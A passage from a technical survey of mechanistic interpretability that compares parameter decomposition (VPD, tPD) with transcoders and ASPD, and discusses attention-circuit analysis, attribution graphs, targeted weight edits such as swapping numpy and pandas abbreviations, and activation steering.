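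How much the loss falls depends on how often the circuits are used. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one circuits, used independently of each other and each on the same share of tokens. VPD can find the two circuits, or two mixtures of them that are both necessary whenever either circuit is.

| Share of tokens that use each circuit | Average number in use, separate circuits | Average number in use, mixtures | Saving from separating them |
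|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |

Separating the circuits is always better, but for circuits in near-constant use the advantage is so small that noise in training could easily hide it. The researcher was not sure that the current method would separate such circuits in practice.

Another researcher has questioned whether mechanisms can be removed one at a time, because several may contribute to the same neuron. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where one mechanism supplies a = 0.8 and another supplies b = 0.6. Its output is 0.4, and removing either contribution reduces it to zero. A model with many neurons like this would need a large share of its parts on every token. VPD found a share of 2.1%, which is evidence against that, at least for a small model and at the accuracy shown above.

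The evidence from larger models is less encouraging. Cao and colleagues tested VPD on one matrix from each of three models, alongside their own method, ASPD, which ties each weight component to a sparse feature of the activations. In the first test, a language model was given four texts on which a component was active and one text from another component, and was asked to pick out the odd one. Guessing gives a score of 0.20. In the second test, they removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how specific the effect was. A score of 1 means the effect was no more specific than that of removing random components.

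| Model | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, ASPD | Specificity, VPD | Specificity, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

The comparison may be unfair to VPD. Cao and colleagues gave it 24,576 subcomponents for the GPT-2 matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues used 3,072 for a matrix of the same size, and they advise staying within about a factor of two of the number needed. The second test also scores edits using sparse autoencoder features, which suits a method built on such features. But VPD's chance-level scores on both larger models are hard to attribute entirely to the settings.

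Cao and colleagues suspect that the final output is too distant a training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. When they also trained VPD to match the matrix's own output, VPD's scores on the first test rose only slightly, to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24, so distance can't be the whole explanation. The faithfulness and masking losses had mixed effects on VPD's results. None of the researchers' tests measured whether unused parts could be removed in any combination, which is the purpose of the masking losses.

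### Short descriptions of weights

VPD searches for the shortest description of the weights that a model uses on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this differs from the shortest description of what the model computes. A computation also includes the nonlinearities, and the importance and frequency penalties don't measure what happens in them.

Two subcomponents of the same size can differ greatly in this respect. Suppose one writes to a single ReLU neuron, whose output follows a line with one bend as its input grows. The other writes to ten neurons with different biases, and their combined output can follow a curve with ten bends, such as an approximation of x². Both have rank one, and if the model uses them equally often, VPD's penalties score them as equally simple, although a person would need much longer to describe the second.

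The penalties also don't account for how parts interact. A list of the 205 subcomponents in use on a token doesn't specify which of them meet at the same neurons or how they affect one another there. The 205 could work independently, or it could be impossible to understand any of them without considering all the others. In a preliminary study of their model, Bushnaq and colleagues found these interactions simpler than the worst case, but they consider this far from conclusive.

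The frequency penalty corrects one known mismatch between rank and simplicity, and there may be others nobody has noticed. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, so they can't yet train for simplicity directly.

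## Parameter components and transcoders compared on one model

Researchers have no general measure of how simple a part is, but they can compare two ways of splitting the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the four-layer model they had decomposed with VPD. They compared how well each method's parts reproduced the model and how easily a judge could recognise what the parts respond to. They also checked how much the parts changed with a larger dictionary or a new training run.

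Transcoders imitate only MLPs, so the reproduction tests left the attention modules unchanged. The researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how far the cross-entropy loss rose above the original model's 2.71. For VPD, each MLP kept only the subcomponents whose predicted importance exceeded a threshold. The transcoders used BatchTopK, with dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents and an average of 8 to 64 active at a time.

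### Three ways to count active parts

A method that uses more parts should reproduce the model better, so the comparison also needs a count of the parts in use. These counts are hard to compare because the parts are different kinds of object. A cross-layer latent can write to the outputs of several MLPs, while a VPD subcomponent belongs to only one of an MLP's two matrices.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used three counts: active parts per module (a transcoder layer or a weight matrix), active parts that contribute to each MLP's output, and the total number of weights in the active parts. The table, which ignores biases, shows what each count would be if every method had 16 active parts per module.

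| Method | Parts per module | Parts behind each MLP output | Weights in use across four MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 16 | 16 | 98,304 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 16 | 40 on average | 172,032 |
| VPD | 16 | 32 | 491,520 |

The first count favors VPD and the third puts it at a disadvantage, because a subcomponent of an MLP matrix contains 3,840 weights and a per-layer latent contains only 1,536. VPD still increased loss less than these transcoders did for a given number of active parts, under every count used.

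VPD's lead depends on the training objective. These transcoders were trained to reconstruct each MLP's output, as is usual, whereas VPD was trained to preserve the model's final predictions, which is much closer to what the test measures. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair, so they also trained transcoders to preserve the final predictions. VPD's lead then disappeared. On the test that suited them best, per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. Much of the original lead therefore came from the difference in training objectives, not from splitting weights instead of activations.

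### Errors that reach the next layer

When several transcoders are in the model at once, their inputs can be set in two ways. With clean inputs, every transcoder reads the activations that the original model would have produced. If errors propagate instead, each transcoder after the first reads a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier ones. A third protocol replaces one MLP at a time and averages the results over the four layers.

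Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders under each protocol and tested them under the others. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders. The first two figures in the middle column are the best that any of these transcoders achieved.

| Training | Increase under the same protocol | Increase under a different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 when errors propagate |
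| Propagating errors | 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 on clean inputs |
| One MLP at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 under all three | 0.32–0.42 under all three |

An increase of 0.18 lowers the probability of the correct next token by about a sixth on average, while an increase of 3 lowers it by 95%. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

The failures suggest that the transcoders had learned to correct for one another's errors. Suppose the first MLP outputs 1 but its transcoder outputs only 0.8, and the second MLP doubles its input. If the second transcoder trains with that error present, it learns to multiply by 2.5 so that it still outputs the correct value, 2. The pair reproduces the model's output, but the second transcoder describes the second MLP incorrectly, because on a clean input of 1 it outputs 2.5 instead of 2.

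VPD masks a random selection of matrices at each training step, so it trains on many mixtures of intact and ablated layers. A masked MLP is also still a piece of the original MLP, with the same nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's stability to both properties and consider the second more fundamental. The experiment can't separate their effects, because none of the transcoders was trained on random mixtures of original and replaced layers. Training a transcoder this way would be the most useful control to add, and might make it much less brittle.

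VPD's stability is also less impressive when one MLP is replaced at a time. Its loss then rose by at least 0.32, about twice as much as with transcoders trained for that protocol. Masking one MLP should do much less harm than masking four, yet VPD's loss rose by nearly the same amount in both cases. In the test of the whole model, keeping only the important subcomponents in all 24 matrices raised the loss by just 0.23. Masking the eight MLP matrices alone should have raised it by less than that, but it raised it by more. The evaluations may have differed. Until someone explains the gap, the exact size of VPD's losses here is less certain than the transcoders' failure outside the conditions they were trained in.

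### More capacity, the same number of parts

To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the capacity of the main decomposition (19,456 to 155,648 subcomponents). They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four runs ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents and about the same sparsity and accuracy. (The earlier figure of 9,972 for the main run uses a different criterion, based on average importance.) Transcoders, however, used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

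A larger dictionary might fill up because it finds features that the smaller one missed, or because it splits features the smaller one already had. To check for this, the researchers compared the output directions of parts from small and large versions, counting two as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one, as splitting would produce. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

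The second percentage makes VPD look better than it is, because a subcomponent with no match can't have several. Even between two VPD runs of equal size that differ only in their random seed, the best matches between output directions average only 0.48, so many subcomponents probably fall below the threshold. The steady number of live subcomponents is much better evidence, and Bushnaq and colleagues report the same stability in every model they have decomposed with VPD or SPD.

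A steady number of subcomponents may not match the number of mechanisms in the model, because the count also depends on the penalties. In their tuning advice, the researchers warn that too weak a frequency penalty tends to give fewer subcomponents, each covering several unrelated things. The test does show that unused capacity alone doesn't make VPD produce narrower parts.

### Finding the intruder

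Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to compare how coherent the parts are, the same kind of odd-one-out test that Cao and colleagues used on VPD. The test mixes passages that activate one part with an intruder passage from another part. If the first part responds to closing brackets, for example, the passage without one should be easy to spot. The two parts are active about equally often, so frequency gives no clue.

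VPD needs a rule for when a subcomponent counts as active, since many have tiny but nonzero importances. Its scores improved drastically when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. They defend this threshold by noting that deleting these weak activations raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. The choice seems reasonable, particularly since BatchTopK already discards a transcoder's weak activations, but VPD's good result depends on the threshold.

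With the threshold, VPD scored about as well on coherence as transcoders trained layer by layer, which reproduced the model less well. It scored better than transcoders trained on the final predictions, though these could reproduce the model better under the protocol they had trained for. Together, the coherence scores and the reproduction tests are the best argument for VPD in the comparison.

Splitting may also help transcoders on this test, because a latent that covers only one narrow context is easier to recognise than a broad one, even if the model's computation contains no such distinction. The test also covers only when a part is active, so a subcomponent could pass it easily and still have an effect that nobody understands.

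### Do two runs find the same parts?

If a model has one correct set of parts, a method should find the same set each time it is trained from a different random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method several times, changing only the random seed. For every part in one run, they found the most similar part in another run, then averaged these similarities.

| Parts compared | Average best cosine similarity |
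|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| VPD input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD output directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD components, after grouping | 0.32 |
| VPD subcomponents, both directions together | 0.28 |
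| VPD directions before training | 0.13 |

VPD does slightly better than transcoders with a similar objective and much worse than the usual layerwise transcoders. The similarity for whole subcomponents, 0.28, is lower than the figures for single directions partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions. Here that product is 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.25. The figure for untrained subcomponents is only 0.01, so the runs have something in common, but they are far from finding the same parts.

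Two runs can differ for harmless reasons. Vigouroux and Sharkey point to mechanisms of higher rank, which can be split into rank-one pieces in more than one way. For example, one run might split a two-dimensional identity matrix along its axes and another along its diagonals. Both pairs of pieces sum to the same matrix, but the best similarity between the runs is 0.71 for the directions and 0.5 for the rank-one matrices. If this were the main cause, grouping the subcomponents into larger components should restore the agreement, but it raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either the grouping step, which the researchers barely tuned, combines the wrong subcomponents, or the runs differ in more than how they split the same mechanisms.

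Vigouroux and Sharkey also describe a more worrying cause, which they call system drift. The query and key subcomponents in an attention layer can both rotate away from the directions the original model uses and still work together. Adversarial masks are supposed to prevent this, because a learned key also has to work with the original query. But the output directions in query and key matrices were consistently less stable than the rest, so some drift probably remains. Other differences may come from stopping training too early.

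Agreement between runs was much stronger when tPD targeted only two prompts on the same four-layer model, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Two seeds gave very similar subcomponents, especially in their input directions. Of the 77 subcomponents from the run on both prompts, 69 had a close match in a run on one of the prompts alone. However, the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 subcomponents on these prompts. With so little data, tPD can merge parts that always occur together, so some of its stability may come from describing the computation more coarsely.

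Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many different sets of components could describe one network equally faithfully, just as many different weight settings work equally well, which is partly why networks are easy to train. They consider consistency desirable but less important than mechanistic faithfulness.

There is a good argument for this, though it sounds a little convenient for a method that scores 0.28. A method can make the same mistake on every run. In Olah's absolute-value network, the latent that falsely suggests memorisation lowers the training loss, so a transcoder could learn it every time. Layerwise transcoders must also reproduce every number in each MLP's output, a stricter target that should by itself make their runs more alike. Some of their latents may also be copies of neurons. The model has 3,072 neurons per layer, and the smaller dictionaries in the seed test had about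 4,000 latents. In another model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most of the recurring latents in a moderately sized dictionary matched a neuron.

Still, if many decompositions are equally good, finding a subcomponent for a certain job in one run is weak evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for it. Two faithful decompositions should at least give the same prediction for the effect of a given weight edit. Comparing these predictions across seeds would test the researchers' view better than comparing directions.

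### How fair was the contest?

VPD's developers ran all of these comparisons themselves, on one small model they had trained. Nothing suggests that they chose weak baselines. Bussmann, who trained the transcoders for the team, had earlier helped to develop BatchTopK. Bussmann had also worked on Matryoshka training, which reduces splitting in sparse autoencoders and would have been a stronger baseline in the splitting test.

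The difference in the amount of training is a more serious problem. VPD trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or about 13.1 billion tokens. Each transcoder run used 500 million tokens, about 26 times fewer. VPD's task was larger because it also decomposed the attention matrices, but the MLPs contain two-thirds of the weights it covered.

The gap in computation is wider still. Vigouroux and Sharkey give a rule for estimating it. Each training step of VPD includes a run of the original model, a forward and backward pass through the importance network, and another such pair for every masked version of the model, including those used to search for harmful masks. In a masked run, a matrix with C subcomponents takes

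2C(d_in + d_out)

operations per token instead of 2·d_in·d_out. For an MLP input matrix with 3,072 subcomponents, that is five times as many. Applied to the published settings, the rule gives roughly 10²⁰ operations for the whole decomposition. This is between four and five times the cost of training the language model, and more than 100 times the cost of training per-layer transcoders with 32,000 latents in each layer.

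A comparison with equal computation could therefore turn out differently. Longer training would probably make the transcoders reconstruct the MLPs more accurately. It is less clear that longer training would make them less brittle, because their objective does not reward performing well under a protocol that isn't used in training.

### An outside test

Cao and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent check, testing both VPD and transcoders on single matrices from three larger models. They trained each method on 2 billion tokens, with a target of 32 active parts per token. Their version of the transcoder approximates a single matrix. Each latent's encoder vector is an input direction and its decoder vector is an output direction, so the latents are rank-one pieces that switch on and off. Unlike VPD's subcomponents, they don't have to sum to the matrix.

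The next table compares the transcoder's intruder scores with VPD's and adds two measures. Overlap is the average share of token types that two parts have in common, so a high value means many parts are redundant. For the last column, a judge rated from 1 to 3 how closely the contexts where a part is active resemble those of the sparse autoencoder feature it affects most. The column shows this rating minus the rating for random pairs.

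| Model | Method | Intruder score | Overlap | Match with affected feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | VPD | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 Small | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | VPD | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-3-8B | VPD | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Transcoder | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

The transcoder did better than VPD in every row. In the editing test, VPD did no better than chance, while the transcoder's edits were 2.5 to 4.3 times as specific as random ones. Cao and colleagues repeated the intruder test with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1, and VPD stayed near chance on the two larger models, so weak importances don't explain its poor scores on those models.

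Poor settings might explain VPD's weak results. Cao and colleagues used the same importance coefficient and learning rates for VPD on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say that these usually need extensive tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues' importance networks had four or five layers, fewer than half as many as the models, which is below the recommended range. They also have their own method to promote. But the variant of VPD that also learned from the matrix's own output adjusted its sparsity automatically and still did only slightly better.

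The two papers disagree about whether VPD's parts are as interpretable as a transcoder's. The simplest reading is that VPD can match transcoders on a small model when its developers tune it, but that nobody has yet shown that it can do so on a large one.

### How far each approach has scaled

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders have been used at a much larger scale than VPD. Anthropic had applied cross-layer transcoders to Claude 3.5 Haiku by early 2025, and OpenAI had applied an autoencoder to a layer of GPT-4. The largest full decomposition with VPD covers 28 million weights.

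The importance network is part of the obstacle. For a four-layer model, its input already has 27,648 numbers per token, and it needs an output for every subcomponent. Its input and output both grow with the model's depth and width. Vigouroux and Sharkey say frontier models are several orders of magnitude larger than the largest model decomposed so far, and point out that engineers would have no known mechanisms to check their progress against.

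Their own solution, tPD, decomposes less of the network. On the toy network with 100 inputs, it recovered the parts for three inputs in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition, and needed as few as five subcomponents per matrix instead of at least 100. The CSS run with tPD took about 7% of the full computation. They have also applied tPD to a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding weights, where it found 248 subcomponents for the two import prompts.

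Cao and colleagues reached a larger scale with ASPD, a method with looser requirements. They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small together, using 442,368 components, and a single matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Like a transcoder, ASPD learns to reproduce each matrix's output on real activations. It leaves out the losses that make VPD's parts sum to the weights and keep the output unchanged under any combination of ablations, so its larger scale doesn't show that VPD's stricter decomposition can scale as well.

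## Attention circuits and weight edits built from components

The comparison between VPD and transcoders left out attention because transcoders replace only MLPs. VPD also splits the attention matrices, so researchers can use it to study why a head attends to one token rather than another. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so a researcher who knows what it does can try to change it.

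### Splitting an attention score

An attention score is the dot product of a query, W_Q r, and a key, W_K s, where r and s are the residual-stream vectors at the current position and an earlier one. Once VPD has split both matrices into rank-one subcomponents, the query and the key are sums as well:

W_Q r = Σ_c U_c(V_c·r)

W_K s = Σ_d U′_d(V′_d·s)

Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent d:

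score = Σ_c Σ_d (V_c·r)(U_c·U′_d)(V′_d·s)

The first factor is how much of the query subcomponent's input direction is present at the current position, and the last is the same quantity for the key subcomponent at the earlier position. For a given head and distance between the two positions, the middle factor depends only on the weights. VPD's subcomponents cover all the heads in a layer, but each head uses its own slice of U_c and U′_d, so a pair can be strong in one head and weak in another. The model also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the middle factor changes with distance. For example, a pair can raise the score of the previous token and lower the score of a token 50 places back.

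SVD of a query-key product pairs each query direction with a single key direction. In the sum over subcomponents, by contrast, one query subcomponent can combine with many key subcomponents. The second layer of the four-layer model had 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, giving 720 possible pairs.

One of those query subcomponents, q:308, reads verbs such as "is" and "seems". It combines with k:218, which reads the word "it". If the verb reading is 3, the "it" reading is 2 and the middle factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score, which multiplies the unnormalised attention weight on "it" by about 20. If the earlier word is "she", the key reading is near zero and the pair adds almost nothing.

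The reading of q:308 is high on most such verbs, but its causal importance is usually high only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier. This puzzled Bushnaq and colleagues at first, but it happens because removing the query has no effect without a matching key. The detector is crude, since a verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### One pair, several heads

The largest query and key subcomponents in that layer, q:316 and k:329, are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Together they are responsible for the model's general tendency to attend to the previous token. In several heads, their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones.

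Bushnaq and colleagues tested the pair by first ablating the query subcomponents one at a time. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any of the others had no distinguishable effect. They then subtracted only the pair's contribution from the attention scores, and attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

Someone who studied whole heads would probably have attributed this behaviour to one head, which places about 60% of its attention on the previous token. They would have missed that other heads contribute to the behaviour and that the same head does other things. For example, q:316 also combines with k:119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines, and together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The range of distances over which they do this differs from head to head.

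The output directions of query and key subcomponents were the least stable across training runs. The strengths of the query-key pairs may be more reproducible, because the dot product of the two directions stays the same if both rotate together. Comparing pair strengths across runs would show whether they are.

Cao and colleagues used ASPD to find similar pairs in GPT-2 Small, in heads that earlier research had linked to the name task. One head marks the repeated name so that later heads avoid copying it. Removing one query-key pair from this head's weights greatly reduced its attention to that name. In a head that continues repeated patterns, they found a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names. Removing both components suppressed the head's usual pattern. The key component was broader than they had hoped, because it responded to tokens after any name rather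 than only after "John".

### Closing a bracket

To follow a computation through several layers, Bushnaq and colleagues build attribution graphs whose nodes are subcomponents at particular positions. The edge from subcomponent c′ to subcomponent c has the weight

(∂a_c/∂a_c′) · a_c′ · g_c′

where a is the amount of a subcomponent's input direction that is present and g is its importance. They block the gradient through all other subcomponents, so an edge measures only a direct effect.

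Most prompts use hundreds of subcomponents, so the researchers also retrain the importances for a single prediction to keep as few of them as possible. One method requires the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks on everything outside the graph. The other uses the importances themselves as masks, which more or less deletes everything outside the graph. The table shows the results for "The princess lost", where the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

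| Parts in graph | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The model completes the prompt "< u , v" with ">" at a probability of 0.547. The two graphs for this prompt have 14 and 158 parts. The 14 parts are again sufficient when the rest are removed, but they fail completely under adversarial masks.

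A small graph can do better than the whole model because deleting the rest of the model also removes competing predictions. Suppose the small graph gives ">" a score of 2 and ")" a score of 0, so ">" has a probability of 0.88. In the rest of the model, one part adds 5 to the score for ")" and another subtracts 5 from it. Keeping both parts or deleting both leaves the probability of ">" at 0.88, but deleting only the part that subtracts lowers it to 0.05. An explanation that omits both parts gives the right answer but leaves out the fact that the model has to suppress ")".

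In the larger graph, q:316 in the second layer moves information about "<" to the position of "v", using both the previous-token key and the punctuation key. This information helps trigger a more specific query in the third layer, which matches keys for opening brackets and similar marks. Two MLP subcomponents, in the third and fourth layers, then raise the score of ">". Removing both from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046. The model then favours other marks such as ")", so it apparently still has the information that something needs closing.

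The main pathway in the 14-part graph runs from "<" to the third layer's attention without using the second layer's attention. But in the original model, removing the second layer's attention outputs at "v" lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-part graph has no effect when the importances are used as masks, but lowers the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks. Using the importances as masks therefore fails to reveal a step that the model needs.

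That is better evidence against the small graph than its failure under attack. An attack tuned to one prompt can exploit interference from idle circuits, so some of the 158 parts may be there only to resist the attack. Bushnaq and colleagues think all the parts in their larger graphs probably play some role, but they don't try to explain every one.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

One of these graphs isn't enough to compute the model's output, because an edge gives the strength of one part's influence on another but not the function that connects them. The neuron in the earlier example computes ReLU(a + b − 1), with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, so removing either contribution turns it off. A neuron that computed ReLU(a + b) would stay on with either contribution alone. The gradient is 1 in both cases, so both neurons produce the same two edges, 0.8 and 0.6.

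Gradients also underestimate the effect of large changes when a softmax is saturated, the same problem that affected APD. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as a basic picture of information flow and say they have not yet explained the computation itself.

### Rewriting an emoticon

Editing a part tests more directly whether someone understands it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" would be followed by "o" instead of ")". The colon has many other uses, so they could not simply remap it. Instead, they edited one of six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon.

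They kept its input direction V and replaced its output direction U:

W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ

Here û is the unit vector for "o" in the unembedding matrix, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit uses a minus sign because V·x happens to be negative on emoticons. If V·x is −4 and α is 3, the edited part adds 12û, which raises the score of "o". Where V·x is close to zero, the edit changes almost nothing.

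For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters (small low-rank updates) for the same matrix. The training rewarded predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to the predictions on the 20 tokens either side. They measured side effects by the KL divergence on those nearby tokens and on general text.

| LoRA training examples | Side effects on nearby tokens | Side effects on text in general |
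|---|---|---|
| 10 | Smaller than the manual edit's | Larger than the manual edit's |
| 947 | Smaller than the manual edit's | Smaller than the manual edit's |

The larger LoRA therefore did better on both measures. The researchers also call the example "cherry picked", because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons. But this was the first editing technique they tried, and it ignored the fourth layer, which lies between the edit and the output.

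The manual edit needed no training examples, but the decomposition behind it took several times as much computation as training the language model. The LoRAs also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent's importance to find the emoticons to train on. Bushnaq and colleagues think such edits could be useful where labelled examples are scarce or where someone needs to understand the change.

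Cao and colleagues found that VPD's edits were no more specific than random edits, whether they targeted single features or groups of up to 50. For groups, VPD's edits were 0.4 to 0.9 times as specific as random edits, while ASPD's were 1.8 to 11.1 times as specific. But no method was precise in absolute terms. They measured specificity by dividing the change in the target features by the change in the others, and the highest score for any method was 0.053.

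### Decomposing only the part that matters

Someone who wants to change one behaviour doesn't need a decomposition of the whole model. The targeted method, tPD, uses two streams of data. The target stream contains the inputs of interest, and the non-target stream contains ordinary text from the model's training distribution. Vigouroux and Sharkey write each masked matrix as

W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, where Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ

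Δ is a tiny remainder in VPD, but in tPD it is a catch-all component that can hold most of the model. On target inputs, an attack sets the masks and can remove any amount of Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays at full strength and only the subcomponents are randomly ablated. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of input but not to Δ, so mechanisms that matter only for ordinary text end up in Δ.

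The second stream limits side effects. Without it, as in the pentagon network with a single target feature, the subcomponents can have arbitrary weights in directions that the target inputs never use. Suppose the target activation is always (1, 0) and W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The table compares two possible subcomponents, both with U = (1, 0).

| V | Contribution on the target | Output for (0, 1) before removal | Output for (0, 1) after removal |
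|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−5, 1) |

The two subcomponents are indistinguishable on the target data, but removing the second badly damages the model on other inputs. With tPD, training on ordinary text repeatedly removes some or all of each unused subcomponent from an otherwise intact model, as an edit does, so this training favours the first subcomponent.

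In the toy network with 100 inputs, tPD needed only a fifth as many training steps as a full decomposition. The parts it recovered for the three target inputs stayed inactive on the other 97.

### A submodel for CSS

To test whether the 1,638 subcomponents from their CSS decomposition were enough to predict CSS, Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted everything else from the four-layer model. The remaining model had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English, it tended to predict "the" over and over.

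Removing the model's knowledge of CSS is harder, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also active on other text. The researchers looked for subcomponents that were often active on CSS but rarely elsewhere. One helps to predict units such as "px" after a number. Another responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Subtracting any one of three such subcomponents from the full model made its predictions worse on CSS but didn't change them on other languages. Each test removed only one subcomponent, so the tests don't show that tPD can remove all of the model's knowledge of CSS.

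Redundant mechanisms also make a skill harder to erase, because tPD may keep one as a subcomponent and leave its substitute in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this by removing each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from the isolated circuit. If the removal does much more damage in the isolated circuit, Δ probably contains a substitute. They found many missed parts in a deliberately redundant toy network, where either of two attention layers can copy a number. They also found signs of missed parts in the CSS decomposition, but not in the one for the numpy and pandas prompts.

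### Swapping np and pd

Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". tPD found 248 subcomponents for these prompts in the 12-layer model. Some mattered for only one prompt and others for both. The shared ones included general subcomponents, such as one active at the start of every line.

Removing the parts specific to one library erased its abbreviation and left other predictions almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, without ordinary text or Δ. That version reproduced both completions, but removing any of its subcomponents had large side effects.

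They then tried to swap the abbreviations. They chose a pair of subcomponents in an attention value matrix and another pair in an MLP output matrix. Within each pair, they kept the input directions and swapped the output directions, rescaling them to compensate for differences in input strength. For example, if the numpy subcomponent has an input strength of 4 on its prompt and the pandas subcomponent has an input strength of 2 on its own, the length of the "pd" direction must be halved when it moves to the numpy subcomponent.

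The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in longer pieces of code. On most tokens of ordinary text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1. The model still predicted "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts, so the edit had changed the associations and not how the model predicts the two tokens in general.

This is the best evidence so far that parameter components can support precise edits. The training never optimised for swapping, and the researchers tried only these two pairs, so they did not select a success from many failures. But the target was unusually easy because each association is a short memorised sequence with a single correct next token. A fact about the world can appear in many wordings and affect many other answers. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect editing such facts to need more work.

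### Steering activations instead

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without editing its weights. Researchers usually average the activations on examples that show a behaviour, subtract the average on examples that don't, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream at every token. This takes little compute and requires no decomposition, but the added vector affects every later computation that reads any part of it.

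In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered one behaviour at a time in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and had another model rate the responses for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007.

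The effects were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the responses admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector changes as it passes through later layers. For the larger effects, they were right 68–78% of the time about whether a behaviour would increase or decrease.

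These results don't show that tPD edits are more precise than steering. Thoroughness affects almost every sentence a model writes, while the abbreviation for numpy matters in very few places. A fair comparison would use both methods to change the same behaviour in the same model.

Steering and weight edits can also express different changes. A fixed steering vector v adds the same amount on every input, while a rank-one weight edit ukᵀ adds u(k·x), which depends on the input x. Trained steering methods reduce this difference by letting the added vector depend on the activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of steering and weight updates have similar effects when the changes are small, depending on where in the layer the steering happens. Steering after each layer came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning in average accuracy,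 while training only 0.04% as many parameters.

Adila and colleagues also explain why neither approach can always replace the other. Suppose a layer outputs x + ReLU(x), where x comes through the residual stream and ReLU(x) from the MLP. Scaling the MLP's output weights changes only the second term, so it can't alter the output when x is negative. Scaling the layer's whole output changes both terms by the same factor. They found that training both edits together, while keeping them from learning the same directions, improved results by up to 3.8% over either alone.

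The most direct comparison comes from Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, who turned steering vectors into weight edits. For an attention head or neuron with output matrix W, mean input μ and steering vector v, the edit is

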